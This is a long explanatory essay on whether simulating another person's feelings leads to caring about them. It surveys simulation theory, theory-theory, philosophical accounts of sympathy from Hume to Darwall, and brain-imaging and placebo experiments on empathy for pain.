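# From understanding to caring: does simulating other people's states produce concern for them?

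## What does it mean to simulate another mind, and what counts as caring?

Philosophers and psychologists use "mindreading" to mean working out what another individual believes, wants or feels, by any method. Nearly everyone past early childhood does it all day, mostly without noticing. The debate over how they do it has been going on since the 1980s. Some hold that people use their own minds as a model of the other person's, while others hold that people apply general knowledge about minds. Most of those involved treat this as a debate about knowledge, but it also has a moral side, because some people think that whoever works out your feelings by partly reproducing them will end up caring how you feel.

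Suppose you are in an office kitchen, and a colleague reaching across the counter for the milk accidentally puts her palm against a kettle that has just boiled. She snatches her hand away and hisses through her teeth. Within a second you know that it hurts, and you expect her to go to the cold tap.

### Two ways to know that it hurts

Suppose you simulate the mind of a woman who has burned her palm. You imagine the scene as it must look from where she stands and pretend to have the beliefs and desires she presumably has: this is burning me, cold water helps, the tap is behind me, make it stop. Your own emotional and decision-making processes then run as they would if the palm were yours. They produce a faint state somewhat like pain and a decision to get the hand under water. Without acting on the decision, you attribute both results to her and conclude that she is in pain and is about to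 turn to the tap.

A theorist starts from the same sight and adds stored generalisations: metal that holds boiling water burns skin, burned skin hurts, people in pain want the pain to stop, and people tend, other things being equal, to do what they believe will get them what they want. The theorist infers from these premises, usually too quickly to notice, that the other person is in pain and will go to the tap. The theorist need not be in any state resembling pain at any stage.

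An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can work through an aerodynamics textbook, or she can put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. Stich and Nichols (1992) use this comparison in *Folk Psychology* and point out that someone predicting another person's behavior already has a model, her own mind.

The two methods are hard to tell apart from the outside. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum build computational models of how people infer goals from watching actions, and they first took their work to support the theory side. But Gordon notes in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* that they also granted that a model in which observers run their own planning process in reverse would fit the same data just as well.

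### Simulation theory

Simulation is mindreading by running one's own decision or emotion processes on another person's situation and attributing the result to that person. Simulation theory is the view that simulation plays a central part in how people understand each other. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed it independently in 1986, and Alvin Goldman adopted it in 1989 and later gave it its fullest defence.

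The three disagree about what simulation involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes three stages in Goldman's version: you undergo a simulated state, recognise it by introspection as, for example, pain, and judge that the other person is in that state. Gordon drops the middle stage. In his version, you become the colleague in imagination, and within the pretence the kitchen looks as it does to her. You do this without inspecting a state of your own and transferring it to her.

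Heal restricts simulation to states that lead to one another for reasons. If someone with a burn wants relief and believes that water will bring it, they have a reason to go to the tap, so you can simulate that step. But the burn causes their pain without being a reason for it, and on Heal's account merely causal steps, such as a drug's effect on someone's mood, call for theory. Goldman would include pain through what he calls low-level simulation, an automatic response in which seeing someone's pain or disgust activates some of the machinery that produces one's own. This disagreement matters because anyone who argues that simulation leads to concern needs a version that includes feelings, and Heal's is mainly about reasoning.

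Under the definition the Encyclopedia entry adopts, a simulated state must resemble the original and also come from the same kind of mechanism, put to a second use. Resemblance alone would count too many states as simulations. In one of the entry's examples, a super-reasoner constructs a mental image of a banana from detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her visual system. Her image may be very like what you see when you look at a banana, but it isn't a simulation because she produced it from theory.

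Simulation theorists call this second use running the mechanism "offline". Stich and Nichols, who are critics of the theory, explain the idea most plainly. Normally your beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which passes its decision to the mechanisms that move your body. To run the system offline, you feed it pretend beliefs and desires and cut its link to those mechanisms, so its decision serves as a prediction instead of causing an action. Because the link is cut, you don't hold your own unhurt hand under the tap.

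This account is much clearer about action than about feeling. In a manuscript passage that Stich and Nichols quote, Gordon says the emotional systems also run offline, and that their outputs end up "not as intentions and emotions but as anticipations" of the other person's intentions and emotions. On that description, a simulated pain is a prediction of pain and need not hurt. Goldman's examples involve more feeling. Seeing a disgusted face can produce disgust in the observer, which is sometimes conscious and then feels rather like ordinary disgust.

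Simulators use their own minds as stand-ins for other people's, so the method works only to the extent that the two minds are alike. Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that someone who imagines being a suspension bridge in a wind is only consulting what she knows about bridges, and asked why imagining being another person should be any different. Heal and Goldman answered that one human mind works much like another, so people can simulate each other without knowing how minds work. But this reliance on likeness leads to a characteristic kind of mistake. In Gordon's account, people begin by projecting their own outlook and then correct it where it fails, and they can easily correct too little. A cook with heat-hardened hands, for example, may well underrate a colleague's burn.

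### The theory-theory, and the truce

The theory-theory is the view that people read minds mostly by theory-based modelling, that is, by applying general knowledge of how minds work rather than running their own mental processes in the other person's place. Its supporters think this knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar, so the view can be true even though few people could state what they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* traces the idea to Wilfrid Sellars in 1956. Supporters disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and others think children acquire it roughly as scientists develop theories, by forming hypotheses and revising them when predictions fail. Alan Leslie and others think its core is innate and matures in a specialised part of the mind.

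Heal (2003), in *Replication and Functionalism*, an essay that goes back to 1986, gives an unflattering picture of the attitude involved: we view other people "as we view stars, clouds or geological formations", as complicated objects whose insides we have to guess at. (The vocabulary is a trap here. Psychologists often say "theory of mind" when they mean mindreading in general, so a child who "has a theory of mind" may for all that be a simulator.)

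Each side has used people's errors as evidence against the other. Simulation theorists expect people to make the cook's mistake of crediting others with the reactions they would have themselves. Stich and Nichols point instead to experiments in which people repeatedly mispredict others' behaviour, even though they seem similar enough to those others and seem to have the right inputs. Errors like these would be expected if people were consulting a patchy folk theory, but running the same machinery on the same inputs ought to give the right answer.

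Hardly anyone now thinks that people use only one method. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, treat both as legitimate and think the open question is when people use each. Goldman himself accepts that general knowledge helps people choose the pretend inputs. Suppose that your colleague had stitches in her hand an hour ago, the local anaesthetic has not worn off, and she leans that hand on the hot kettle without flinching. If you only simulated her state, you would conclude that she was in pain. You need to know what anaesthetics do to realise that she feels nothing and should check her hand. Most real cases probably mix the two methods, so a claim that simulation makes people care has to be about what simulation adds to the mixture.

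### What the word "empathy" runs together

The word "empathy" is little help in stating that claim, because people use it for the understanding, the caring and several things in between. In *These Things Called Empathy*, the social psychologist Batson (2011) lists eight uses of the word and attributes the confusion to researchers using it to answer two different questions. One is how people can know what another person is thinking and feeling. The other is what leads people to respond with care to another person's suffering.

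Emotional contagion is catching another person's feeling without necessarily knowing that it comes from them. If a colleague burns her palm in the kitchen while you sit at a desk outside, you may hear a sharp breath, see a few people stiffen, and become tense without knowing why. Vicarious affect is the wider term for any feeling in an observer that is caused by, and resembles, what another person feels or what the observer thinks they feel. Contagion is its crudest form and can happen without your thinking about your colleague at all. Vicarious affect can also occur when the other person isn't feeling anything you could catch. If she cheerfully tells you about the burn the next day, your palm may still prickle as you picture it. Some matching reactions are neither contagion nor vicarious affect, as when the kettle crashes to the floor and you both jump. Batson warns that reacting alike to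 a shared situation does not by itself mean that either person caught a feeling from the other.

Personal distress is self-focused discomfort at another's suffering. Batson distinguishes being distressed *by* her state from feeling *as* she feels. If you feel a twinge in your palm but it doesn't trouble you, you have vicarious affect without distress. If her blister turns your stomach, your distress doesn't match her state, because she is in pain but not nauseous. You could relieve that distress either by running the tap for her or by leaving the kitchen.

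Someone who does leave may be badly distressed and feel no empathic concern. Empathic concern is a warm feeling *for* another person, such as sympathy or tenderness. People also differ in which of the two they tend to feel. Batson cites a 1995 finding by Milner, Halsey and Fultz that parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at seeing an infant cry, while parents at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion.

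Concern need not match anything the other person feels. If your colleague faints, she no longer feels any pain for you to share, but you will probably worry about her more. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, gives the example of an unconscious accident victim. Concern can also be mistaken. You could feel very sorry for the woman with the anaesthetised hand over pain she does not have.

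These reactions also seem to develop at different ages. Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry, and many psychologists interpret this as contagion. Batson is unconvinced, because in the best-known experiment, by Sagi and Hoffman in 1976, the babies were about an hour away from a feed and may have cried along to get food. Concern develops later. In one comparison that Spaulding and colleagues describe, one-year-olds showed neither interest in nor concern for a crying child, eighteen-month-olds showed more interest, and two-year-olds showed the most sympathy and were the most ready to help. Spaulding and colleagues suggest that a child has to control her own distress before she can attend to someone else's, which would explain why concern comes after contagion.

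Concern is a feeling, while altruistic motivation is the goal of promoting someone's welfare for its own sake, not as a means to your own relief or reward. Batson's main hypothesis is that the feeling produces the goal. Experiments have to test this, because the feeling could conceivably occur without the goal. You might feel great tenderness towards your colleague but ultimately want her gratitude, or want to avoid feeling guilty tonight. A rough test is how you would react if somebody else got to the ice first. You would simply be glad if her welfare was your goal, but a little put out if you wanted something else as well.

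Helping is also distinct from caring. Batson and Lishner (2009) use "altruism" for the motive and "helping" for behaviour that benefits someone, whatever the motive. You may badly want her hand to heal but do nothing because you are watching on a video call from another city. You may also rush to turn on the tap for her because your manager is looking, or because you can't bear the noise. An observer can see that someone helped, but this is poor evidence of why they did.

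Some of the disagreement about empathy is only about words. When the primatologist Frans de Waal commented on Batson's 2009 essay, Batson replied that de Waal meant feeling as another feels, while he meant feeling for another. But they also disagreed about whether concern depends on shared feeling. De Waal's model, as Batson reads it, builds concern on a core of shared feeling, so that nobody could feel concern without sharing the other's feeling, which Batson doubts.

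Simulation theorists set out to explain how people know one another's minds, not to settle that dispute. In a chess example near the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, you put yourself in an opponent's place to work out her next move, without any benevolence towards her. In the kitchen, the theorist has beliefs about the burn, which by themselves seem to give no motive to help your colleague or harm her. The simulator has the same beliefs and perhaps also feels a faint version of the pain. Does feeling that pain lead a person who understands someone to care about her, when theory alone would not?

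## Why would simulating a person's feelings make you care about that person?

To think that simulators come to care is to think that a way of finding out what your colleague feels can turn into a wish for her to be all right. That takes several steps, and people who like the idea tend to run them together. Set out separately, they are these:

1. When you simulate someone, you run your own emotional and motivational systems on their situation.
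2. Running those systems gives you some real feeling, and not just a prediction of theirs.
3. The feeling moves you to act.
4. What you then try to bring about is the other person's good.
5. Theory-based modelling gives you only beliefs about the person, and beliefs alone move nobody to act.

In the kitchen example, your wince would make you get up and run the tap for her, while the theorist, who knows just as much about the burn, would stay in his chair. If beliefs alone could motivate people, he might get up too, and simulation would be only one way of coming to care. Anyone who denies that beliefs alone can motivate will regard theory-based modelling as motivationally neutral, so understanding a person that way would not by itself incline you to help or harm them.

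### Who believes which premise

David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) gives the classic description of how a feeling passes from one person to another. Hume calls a pain an impression and the thought of a pain an idea, and he holds that the two differ only in force and vividness. In the section *Of the love of fame*, he says that you first learn of another person's feeling from its outward signs, which give you an idea of it. That idea can then become so vivid that it turns into "the very passion itself". In his account, the extra vividness comes from your awareness of yourself, which is as vivid to you as anything can be. Some of that vividness spreads to whatever you connect with yourself, so you sympathise more readily with people who resemble you, live near you or belong to your family.

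So Hume plainly asserts that the feeling is real. The premise about beliefs also comes from him, since he holds elsewhere in the *Treatise* that reason alone never moves anyone to act. But his account supports simulation theorists less than it seems to. His observer first infers what the other person feels from its effects and only then shares the feeling, which is more like applying a theory than simulating. He also distinguishes sympathy from benevolence. Sympathy in his sense spreads anger and good cheer as readily as pain, while benevolence, the desire for another person's happiness, is a separate instinct that usually accompanies love, though Hume thinks nature could have attached it to hatred.

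In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith argued that sympathy begins with imagination. You imagine yourself in the sufferer's place, and so you feel something somewhat like what he feels, but weaker. Philosophers have often read this as an early version of simulation theory. Nanay, in *Adam Smith’s concept of sympathy and its contemporary interpretations*, thinks they are wrong, because many of Smith's examples involve no matching feeling. Smith's spectator pities a madman who is laughing and singing, and grieves for the dead. In these cases, the spectator feels what he would feel if he were in that state and could somehow be aware of it.

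Smith did not expect sympathy to move people very far, either. In a famous passage, a man who is going to lose his little finger tomorrow lies awake all night, but he sleeps soundly after hearing that an earthquake has swallowed China. What would stop the same man from sacrificing all those strangers to save his finger, Smith thinks, is reason, principle and conscience rather than fellow-feeling. (Conscience for Smith grows out of sympathy in the long run, so he isn't quite going over to the other side.)

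In a 1996 essay, Robert Gordon gave the two methods their usual labels. He called theory "cold" because someone using it moves from belief to belief without needing their own emotions or motives, and simulation "hot" because the simulator draws on both. It doesn't follow that theorists are unmoved by their beliefs once they have them. *Sympathy, simulation, and the impartial spectator* (Gordon 1995) connects simulation with ethics through Smith, but the criticism that Nanay reports from it concerns moral judgement. Gordon thinks that Smith confuses imagining yourself in a person's situation with imagining being that person in that situation, and so cannot explain how people assess whether someone's conduct is proper. You could accept all this without thinking that simulators are any kinder than theorists.

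Alvin Goldman comes closest to claiming that simulation leads all the way to helping. His *Empathy, Mind, and Morals* (1992) presents simulation as a rival to the theory-theory, then turns to empathy. In a 1993 paper he wrote that empathy seems to be "a prime mechanism" behind altruistic behaviour. Nichols, in *Mindreading and the Core Architecture of Moral Psychology*, explains how that would have to work. Simulating someone in distress puts you in a state like hers, and because that state is unpleasant, it motivates you to end it by relieving her distress. Goldman's *Simulating Minds* (2006) is mainly about how people know one another's minds, but it supplies a useful term for the next difficulty.

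### If you seal off the pretence, how does the feeling get out?

To simulate someone well, Goldman says, you have to keep your own beliefs and desires from contaminating the pretend ones, and keep the pretend ones from taking over your behaviour. This is called "quarantine". Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, gives an example of why it matters. A woman leaves her treasure in one place, and you see that it is now in another. To predict where she will look, you have to plan her search as if the treasure were still where she left it. If you wanted to steal it, you would go straight to the new place. Gordon thinks that people use the same planning system for both tasks, so a thief who mixed them up would look in the old place and find nothing.

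A competent simulator, then, keeps her pretend states separate from her own. But if she does, it is odd to expect her to end up with a real feeling and a real motive. It would not help the argument either if all pretend states became real, because chess players who simulated their opponents would then start trying to help them win. The argument requires simulated feelings to become real while simulated beliefs, plans and most desires do not.

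Simulating a feeling may make you actually feel it, because running a mental system offline only disconnects it from your muscles, and you can feel a twinge without moving. Hume noticed that people can make themselves feel ill just by imagining illness. On this view, simulated feelings can become real while simulated decisions change nothing, because only the decisions have to reach your muscles to take effect.

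That is a fair defence of the feeling, but it makes the step from feeling to action harder. Hume's own example is someone watching a tragedy who feels grief, terror and indignation along with the characters. She really feels these emotions, yet she stays in her seat and doesn't try to help. The natural explanation is that she knows nobody on the stage needs help, but then whether she acts depends on her beliefs as well as her feelings.

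Gordon's recent work suggests that the states you simulate usually affect your own. He compares the mind to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the last and the encoder identifies only what has changed. He thinks your brain similarly starts by using the same inputs for yourself and for other people, and separates them only when there is reason to. He points to evidence that watching someone else move interferes with your own movement, and that the interference is greater when the other person's movement has a visible goal. If the brain shares inputs by default and has to work to separate them, it is not surprising that some of what you simulate affects you.

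However, Gordon's claim is mainly about facts, such as a puddle in the path. He does not extend it to intentions and motor plans, and with emotions he expects people to adjust for the other person's position. In one of his examples, you see a competitor for an award looking elated near a list of the winners, and you automatically look at the list through her eyes. You have used your own capacity for pleasure to work out what pleased her, but the same news may well make you miserable.

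A person may also simulate someone's feelings without feeling anything. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, treats simulation as a plausible account of how people come to know what others feel, and he points out that it produces a belief. He reserves the term "combined empathy" for cases in which imagining someone's situation also leaves you with a fitting emotion. If he is right, only some simulations produce feeling. That doesn't refute the argument, but it weakens it to a claim about how often, and in whom, simulation produces feeling.

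### Whose pain are you trying to end?

Grant that you now have a real, slightly sore feeling because of your colleague's burn. You could still deal with it by going back to your desk. Nichols compares catching someone's distress to hearing bad music from a stereo: you might fiddle with the knobs until it stops, or you might leave the room. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* tentatively explains the priest and the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan this way. They felt the wounded man's suffering, found it too much, and crossed the road. (How often people do this in experiments is a separate matter.)

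Hume saw that the problem was even sharper on his own theory, which says people tend to hate whatever causes them pain. If pity is a pain that you get from a sufferer, it ought to make you hate her. He answers that the whole tendency of a feeling matters, not just how it feels at the moment. When sympathy is weak, you catch only the sufferer's present pain, and you respond with contempt. When it is strong, you enter into her fortunes generally, so her good luck pleases you and her bad luck hurts you. Hume calls this double sympathy, and he thinks it leads to benevolence, which has the same pattern. He uses this difference between weak and strong sympathy to explain why people look down on moderate poverty but pity a truly wretched beggar. But sympathy can also be too strong to produce tenderness, as when someone watching an execution on the rack is overcome by horror.

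So Hume thinks kindness depends on having enough sympathy to make you think about the person's future, but not so much that you can think only about her present pain. The upper limit has held up fairly well. Kauppinen reports that the psychologist Nancy Eisenberg has long argued that people who fail to regulate a strong shared feeling attend to their own discomfort instead of the other person's problems, and that various studies give this idea modest support. The rest of Hume's explanation assumes much of the concern it is meant to explain, because most people would say that someone who enjoys your good news, suffers over your bad news and follows your prospects already cares about you.

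A simpler reply is that you know whose pain it is, but knowing this isn't enough to make you care about the person. Hume's observer thinks of the feeling as someone else's, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to distinguish Hume's notion of sympathy from contagion. Spaulding and colleagues cite several scholars who think that children must be able to tell themselves from others before they can move from automatic reactions to empathic ones. That seems right, but if the neighbours' drilling gives you a headache, you can know whose drilling it is and shut the window without caring about them.

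Even a selfish person might help her instead of leaving the kitchen, because they would remember at their desk that she was still in pain. That memory therefore does little to explain why you would care about her. Suppose a pill could remove both the twinge and the memory. If you only wanted to be rid of the feeling, the pill would work as well as helping her and take less effort, but people who care about someone don't want such a pill.

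Smith says that when you console a father for the death of his only son, you imagine being the father, with his character, rather than asking what you would feel if you had a son and he died. Your grief is therefore on his account and not on your own. A man can even sympathise with a woman in childbirth, though he can't be afraid of it for himself. Smith was arguing against philosophers who traced all sympathy to self-love, and his examples are good ones against a crude version of their view. But they show only whom the grief is about, not what the sympathiser wants.

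Gordon's idea of shared inputs may give simulation theorists their best answer, although he does not use it this way. Maybe you borrow your colleague's goal and not her pain. Gordon prints a message from the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe, a leading supporter of the theory side, who agrees that people mostly explain actions by what is valuable or good and bring in the agent's desires only as a correction. Someone who explains the dash for the tap this way thinks that cold water would be good now, without specifying for whom. If your own planning starts from the same thought, you are already partly motivated to turn on the tap for her.

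But you would have to sort the goals you picked up by simulating people, because the same reasoning would make your chess opponent's victory good, and a pickpocket's escape too. Even copying someone's goals perfectly can differ from caring about her. Suppose your colleague burns her hand and badly wants to hide it from her manager and go straight back into a meeting. A faithful simulation would make you want her to get back unnoticed, but if you cared about her, you would want her to cool the hand first. Shared feelings raise a similar problem. Kauppinen imagines a beggar who resents a rich man for brushing past him. If you share the resentment, you will be angry with the rich man, which may not help the beggar.

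Stephen Darwall offers an explanation of why empathy and concern can occur separately. In 1998 he distinguished, much as Batson does, between feeling as another person feels, which he calls empathy, and feeling for them, which he calls sympathy. Sympathy responds to a threat to someone's good and includes concern for them for their own sake, so you can feel it for people who feel fine, such as a small child playing happily on the edge of a well. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) adds that a person's good is not the same as what he values, even if helping him to get what he values is nearly always a significant part of it. *In Sympathy with Narrative Characters* (2012) similarly describes empathy in itself as having no relationship to desire, which makes it compatible with any attitude towards the person.

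If sympathy is concern for your colleague's good from the start, we don't need to explain how it comes to be directed at her. But Darwall gets this result by giving up the idea that simulated pain supplies the motive. On his view, simulating her feelings can still engage your concern by helping you appreciate what she is facing. You have to be capable of concern already, though, since a torturer might imagine her pain just as vividly without caring about her. Simulation at most helps to set off a concern that comes from somewhere else.

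### Can a belief move anyone by itself?

Some philosophers think that a belief such as "She has burned her hand badly" can move you to act without help from any desire you already had. This does not seem like something a person could believe and then ignore. The general claim that beliefs alone move nobody to act sounds like common sense, but it seems less plausible when applied to a particular belief like this one.

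Hume's followers have a standard argument against the idea that one state can be both a belief and a desire. You should give up a belief when you find that it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire disposes you to change the world until it matches. Believing that the kettle is hot doesn't incline you to keep it hot or let it cool unless you also want something. Since beliefs and desires respond in opposite ways to a mismatch with the world, it is hard to see how a single state could be both.

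Thomas Nagel replied in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that even if a desire accompanies every action, the desire need not be what started it. People who realise they will be in pain next week want to prevent it, and the realisation explains the desire. He thinks other people's pain can move us in the same way if we fully recognise that they are as real as we are. His argument begins with the old question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" You would not just dislike it but resent it, which means you would think the other person had a reason to stop, namely your pain. You can then hardly deny that there is a similar reason when the pain is someone else's. The argument asks you to imagine changing places, but Nagel takes the motive to come from the judgement you reach, so you need not feel the other person's pain.

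Vilhauer (2024), in *Kant on Rational Sympathy*, finds a related division of labour in Kant's account of sympathy. For Kant, natural sympathy is passive and can dispose people to act wrongly. Practical reason controls rational sympathy, which people exercise by freely imagining themselves in someone else's first-person perspective. They need it to adopt other people's ends when reason alone could not tell them what those ends are. So Kant wants people to do something like simulation, but he wants reason to determine what they do about it. Gordon's distinction between hot and cold methods suggests something closer to the reverse.

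Humeans can answer Nagel by pointing to depression. A badly depressed person may still believe that others are suffering and that he ought to help them, yet feel no inclination to do so. Nagel's defenders can reply that depression blocks a motive the belief would normally supply, so the missing inclination doesn't show that the belief never motivates. Each side seems able to redescribe any case the other offers.

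The argument about simulation may not depend on whether Humeans are right that action requires both a belief and a desire. If they are right, and most people have a standing wish that those around them not suffer, the theorist's belief that your colleague is in pain combines with that wish, and he gets up to run the tap without having simulated anything. The theorist can also care on Nichols's rival account, in which a separate mechanism for concern responds to the mere recognition of distress.

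Hume's own account of sympathy weakens the contrast further. He thought a belief about someone's pain, reached by ordinary inference, can become vivid enough to hurt. The theorist might conclude, without feeling anything, that a burn of that size must be agony, and then feel queasy a second later.

Someone who still thinks that simulation is special could argue instead that nobody would have a standing wish for other people's welfare if they had not simulated others as a child. That may be true, but it is a different argument from the five-step one, and it needs evidence about how children develop.

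### What would count as evidence

Brain research bears most directly on whether people use their own emotional systems to simulate other people's emotions. If they do, people who lose the capacity for an emotion should also get worse at recognising it in others. Patients who lost the emotion but could still recognise it as well as before would be evidence against this. Whether this reuse produces real feeling is harder to test, since a person who winces may be reacting to the sight of a blister and not to anyone's pain. Stories could help, because they let researchers study responses to imagined suffering without an actual sufferer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as an open question whether stories affect people's emotions and motives by the same processes as real situations.

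To find out whether the feeling makes people help, you would have to change how much they feel without changing what they know. You might dull an observer's own pain with a drug and see whether she helps less. To find out what people are trying to achieve by helping, you could offer them an easy way to leave, or some other way to stop the feeling. Those who only want relief should take it, and those who want the other person's good should help anyway.

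A test of the contrast between simulation and theory would need people who understand others' distress without sharing it. If they helped as much as everyone else, that would greatly weaken the claim that people who understand others through theory need a further motivation that only simulation provides. It still would not prove that beliefs can motivate people by themselves, because a Humean could always say that the helpers acted on a desire they already had.

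## Do people register another's pain with the systems that produce their own?

In 2002, Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed the perception-action model of empathy. According to the model, when you pay attention to your colleague's burned palm, your brain automatically activates its representations of being in pain, which you built up by getting hurt yourself. These representations then start some of the bodily reactions that go with pain, unless something inhibits them. If the model is right, the first premise of the argument from simulation to caring is true of pain, because you respond to her burn with your own pain system.

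Much of the early enthusiasm for this idea came from mirror neurons. *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex* recounts that researchers first found these cells in the premotor cortex of macaques, a region that prepares movements. The cells fired both when a monkey performed a particular action and when it watched someone else perform it. *The Role of Cingulate Cortex in Vicarious Pain* explains how the perception-action model extends this to pain: when you see your colleague snatch her hand away, your mirror neurons for the muscles involved become active and stimulate a network that stores your past experience of such pains.

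But a cell that responds to both grasping and the sight of grasping reveals little about pain, or even about why people act. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, point out that someone might give the same push to start a fight or to save a person from an oncoming bus, so copying the movement won't reveal the reason for it. Cells that respond to pain in oneself and in others would be better evidence, but finding them in people requires putting electrodes in their brains. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, could cite only one such neuron from a human patient.

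### The same regions respond

Most of the human evidence therefore comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen to roughly estimate activity in each part of the brain. In the best-known experiment, Tania Singer and her colleagues at University College London studied sixteen couples. According to Innovations Report's *Feeling empathy for a loved-one*, they chose couples because partners are likely to feel empathy for each other. Each woman lay in the scanner with her partner beside it, and a coloured signal showed her which of them was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt.

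In *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004), Singer's team reported that two regions responded both when the woman was in pain and when the signal indicated that her partner was. These were the anterior insula, at the front of a fold deep in the side of the brain, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. Both were more active in women who scored higher on measures of empathy. Areas that register bodily sensation responded only to the woman's own pain. The team concluded that people share the affective side of another's pain, roughly how much it bothers you, but not the sensory side, which includes where it is and whether it burns or stabs.

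The central result has held up well. *Meta-analytic evidence for common and distinct neural networks* (Lamm, Decety and Singer, 2011) combined the full brain images from nine studies and, in a second analysis, the locations of activity from 32. The anterior insula and a neighbouring part of the cingulate cortex responded consistently to other people's pain.

The claim that people share none of the sensory part of another's pain has held up less well. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* describes an experiment in which Avenanti used magnetic pulses to make participants' muscles twitch while they watched a needle go into someone's hand or foot. The twitch weakened in the muscle corresponding to the one they saw pierced, and it weakened most in participants who rated the sensory qualities of the pain highest. Perhaps people map an injury onto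 their own body when they see it, but not when they learn of it from a coloured signal.

### Why overlap isn't enough

Felt pain and observed pain can activate the same area in an fMRI scan without activating the same neurons. The smallest unit in the image, a voxel, covers thousands of neurons, so the two could activate different cells in the same voxel.

Feeling pain and seeing it could also activate the same cells for a reason that has little to do with pain. The anterior insula and the cingulate cortex respond to almost anything that demands attention. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) note in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that activity in these regions was among the most common findings for all kinds of tasks in a database of more than 3,500 imaging studies. Timmers, Park and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is Empathy for Pain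 Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* that a similar network responds when other people are in unpleasant states that don't involve pain. So when a colleague cries out, these regions might only be responding to something bad and important.

Krishnan and colleagues tried to address this by analyzing patterns of activity across the brain. In this kind of analysis, a computer gives each voxel a weight so that the weighted total of activity predicts how much pain a person reports. The researchers then test the pattern on people whose data they didn't use to set the weights. If felt and observed pain use the same process, a pattern that tracks one should also track the other.

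Researchers scanned the brains of 28 people, who received painful heat at three levels and also looked at photographs of injured hands and feet while imagining the injuries were happening to their own bodies. A pattern of brain activity from earlier work on felt pain identified the hotter of two stimuli for every participant, but not the worse of two photographed injuries. A new pattern trained on the photographs identified the worse injury every time, but its 64 per cent success rate with heat was not reliably better than guessing. This second pattern drew mainly on regions that people use to think about other people's thoughts, which seems to fit theory-theory better than simulation theory.

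That is strong evidence against the idea that seeing an injury simply turns on a weaker version of your own pain, but weaker evidence that the two share nothing. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their method to be as sensitive as possible to shared patterns. When they looked only at the regions where the two kinds of activity overlapped, the pattern for each kind of pain failed to predict the other. But the local pattern for observed pain in the cingulate cortex could hardly predict observed pain itself, so its failure to predict people's own pain is not much evidence that the two differ there.

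Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, reached a different conclusion with a much larger sample. Their 238 participants looked at photographs of limbs in painful situations, faces in pain and harmless equivalents, with no instructions except to pay attention. The researchers trained a single pattern of brain activity to separate the painful pictures from the harmless ones, then applied it to scans of other people who had received painful heat. It distinguished high heat from low heat 94 per cent of the time, although none of the training data came from felt pain. The middle of the insula, further back than the area Singer's team had emphasised, was particularly informative.

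Some of what people share when they see an injury is probably specific to pain, and some of it would occur if they saw anything nasty. The same pattern separated upsetting but painless pictures from neutral ones with only 59 per cent accuracy, though that was still better than chance. A pattern trained on the upsetting pictures identified 70 per cent of the painful limb photographs.

Tor Wager worked on both papers, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival laboratories. The two patterns for observed pain are nearly uncorrelated (0.04). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain this, since Krishnan's participants had to rate each picture and theirs did not. The patterns also made different distinctions, Krishnan's between bad injuries and worse ones, and Zhou's only between injuries and harmless scenes. The dispute was still going in January 2025, when *Individual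 differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* described the old consensus as challenged both by people who think the overlap reflects something more general than pain and by others who think there are no shared representations of pain at all.

### Dulling the observer's own pain

Researchers can better test this by changing an observer's own pain and seeing whether their response to someone else's pain changes too. More brain scans of people watching others get hurt may not settle the question, because scans show only correlations.

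Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, did this in Vienna with a fake painkiller. A doctor gave half the participants a pill and told them it was an expensive and highly effective drug. To make this convincing, the experimenters then gave them weak shocks while pretending these were as strong as earlier painful ones. Everyone went into the scanner, where an arrow on a screen showed whether the next shock was for them or for a second person, and whether it would hurt. The second person worked for the experimenters and never received any shocks. The experimenters had made it explicit that she had not taken the drug.

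The analysis covered 102 people. As expected, those who had taken the pill reported less pain from their own shocks, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They also thought the other person was in less pain, by about 0.5 standard deviations, and found it less unpleasant when she got a shock, by about 0.4. Activity in the insula and cingulate regions was also lower during both their own pain and hers, although the reduction for her pain was not clear in the right insula.

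A second experiment, with 50 people, tested whether opioids, the body's own painkillers, were involved. Placebos seem to work partly by releasing them. Everyone received the placebo, but half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect. Compared with people who took only the placebo, those who also took naltrexone felt more pain themselves, rated the other person's pain higher and found it more unpleasant to witness, with differences of 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. Their ratings were about the same as those of people in the first experiment who had not taken the placebo.

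This is much better evidence for reuse than overlapping activity is. The participants knew that the other person had not taken a painkiller, but still rated her pain as if some of their own relief applied to her. The cook with heat-hardened hands makes the same mistake, which simulation theorists predict.

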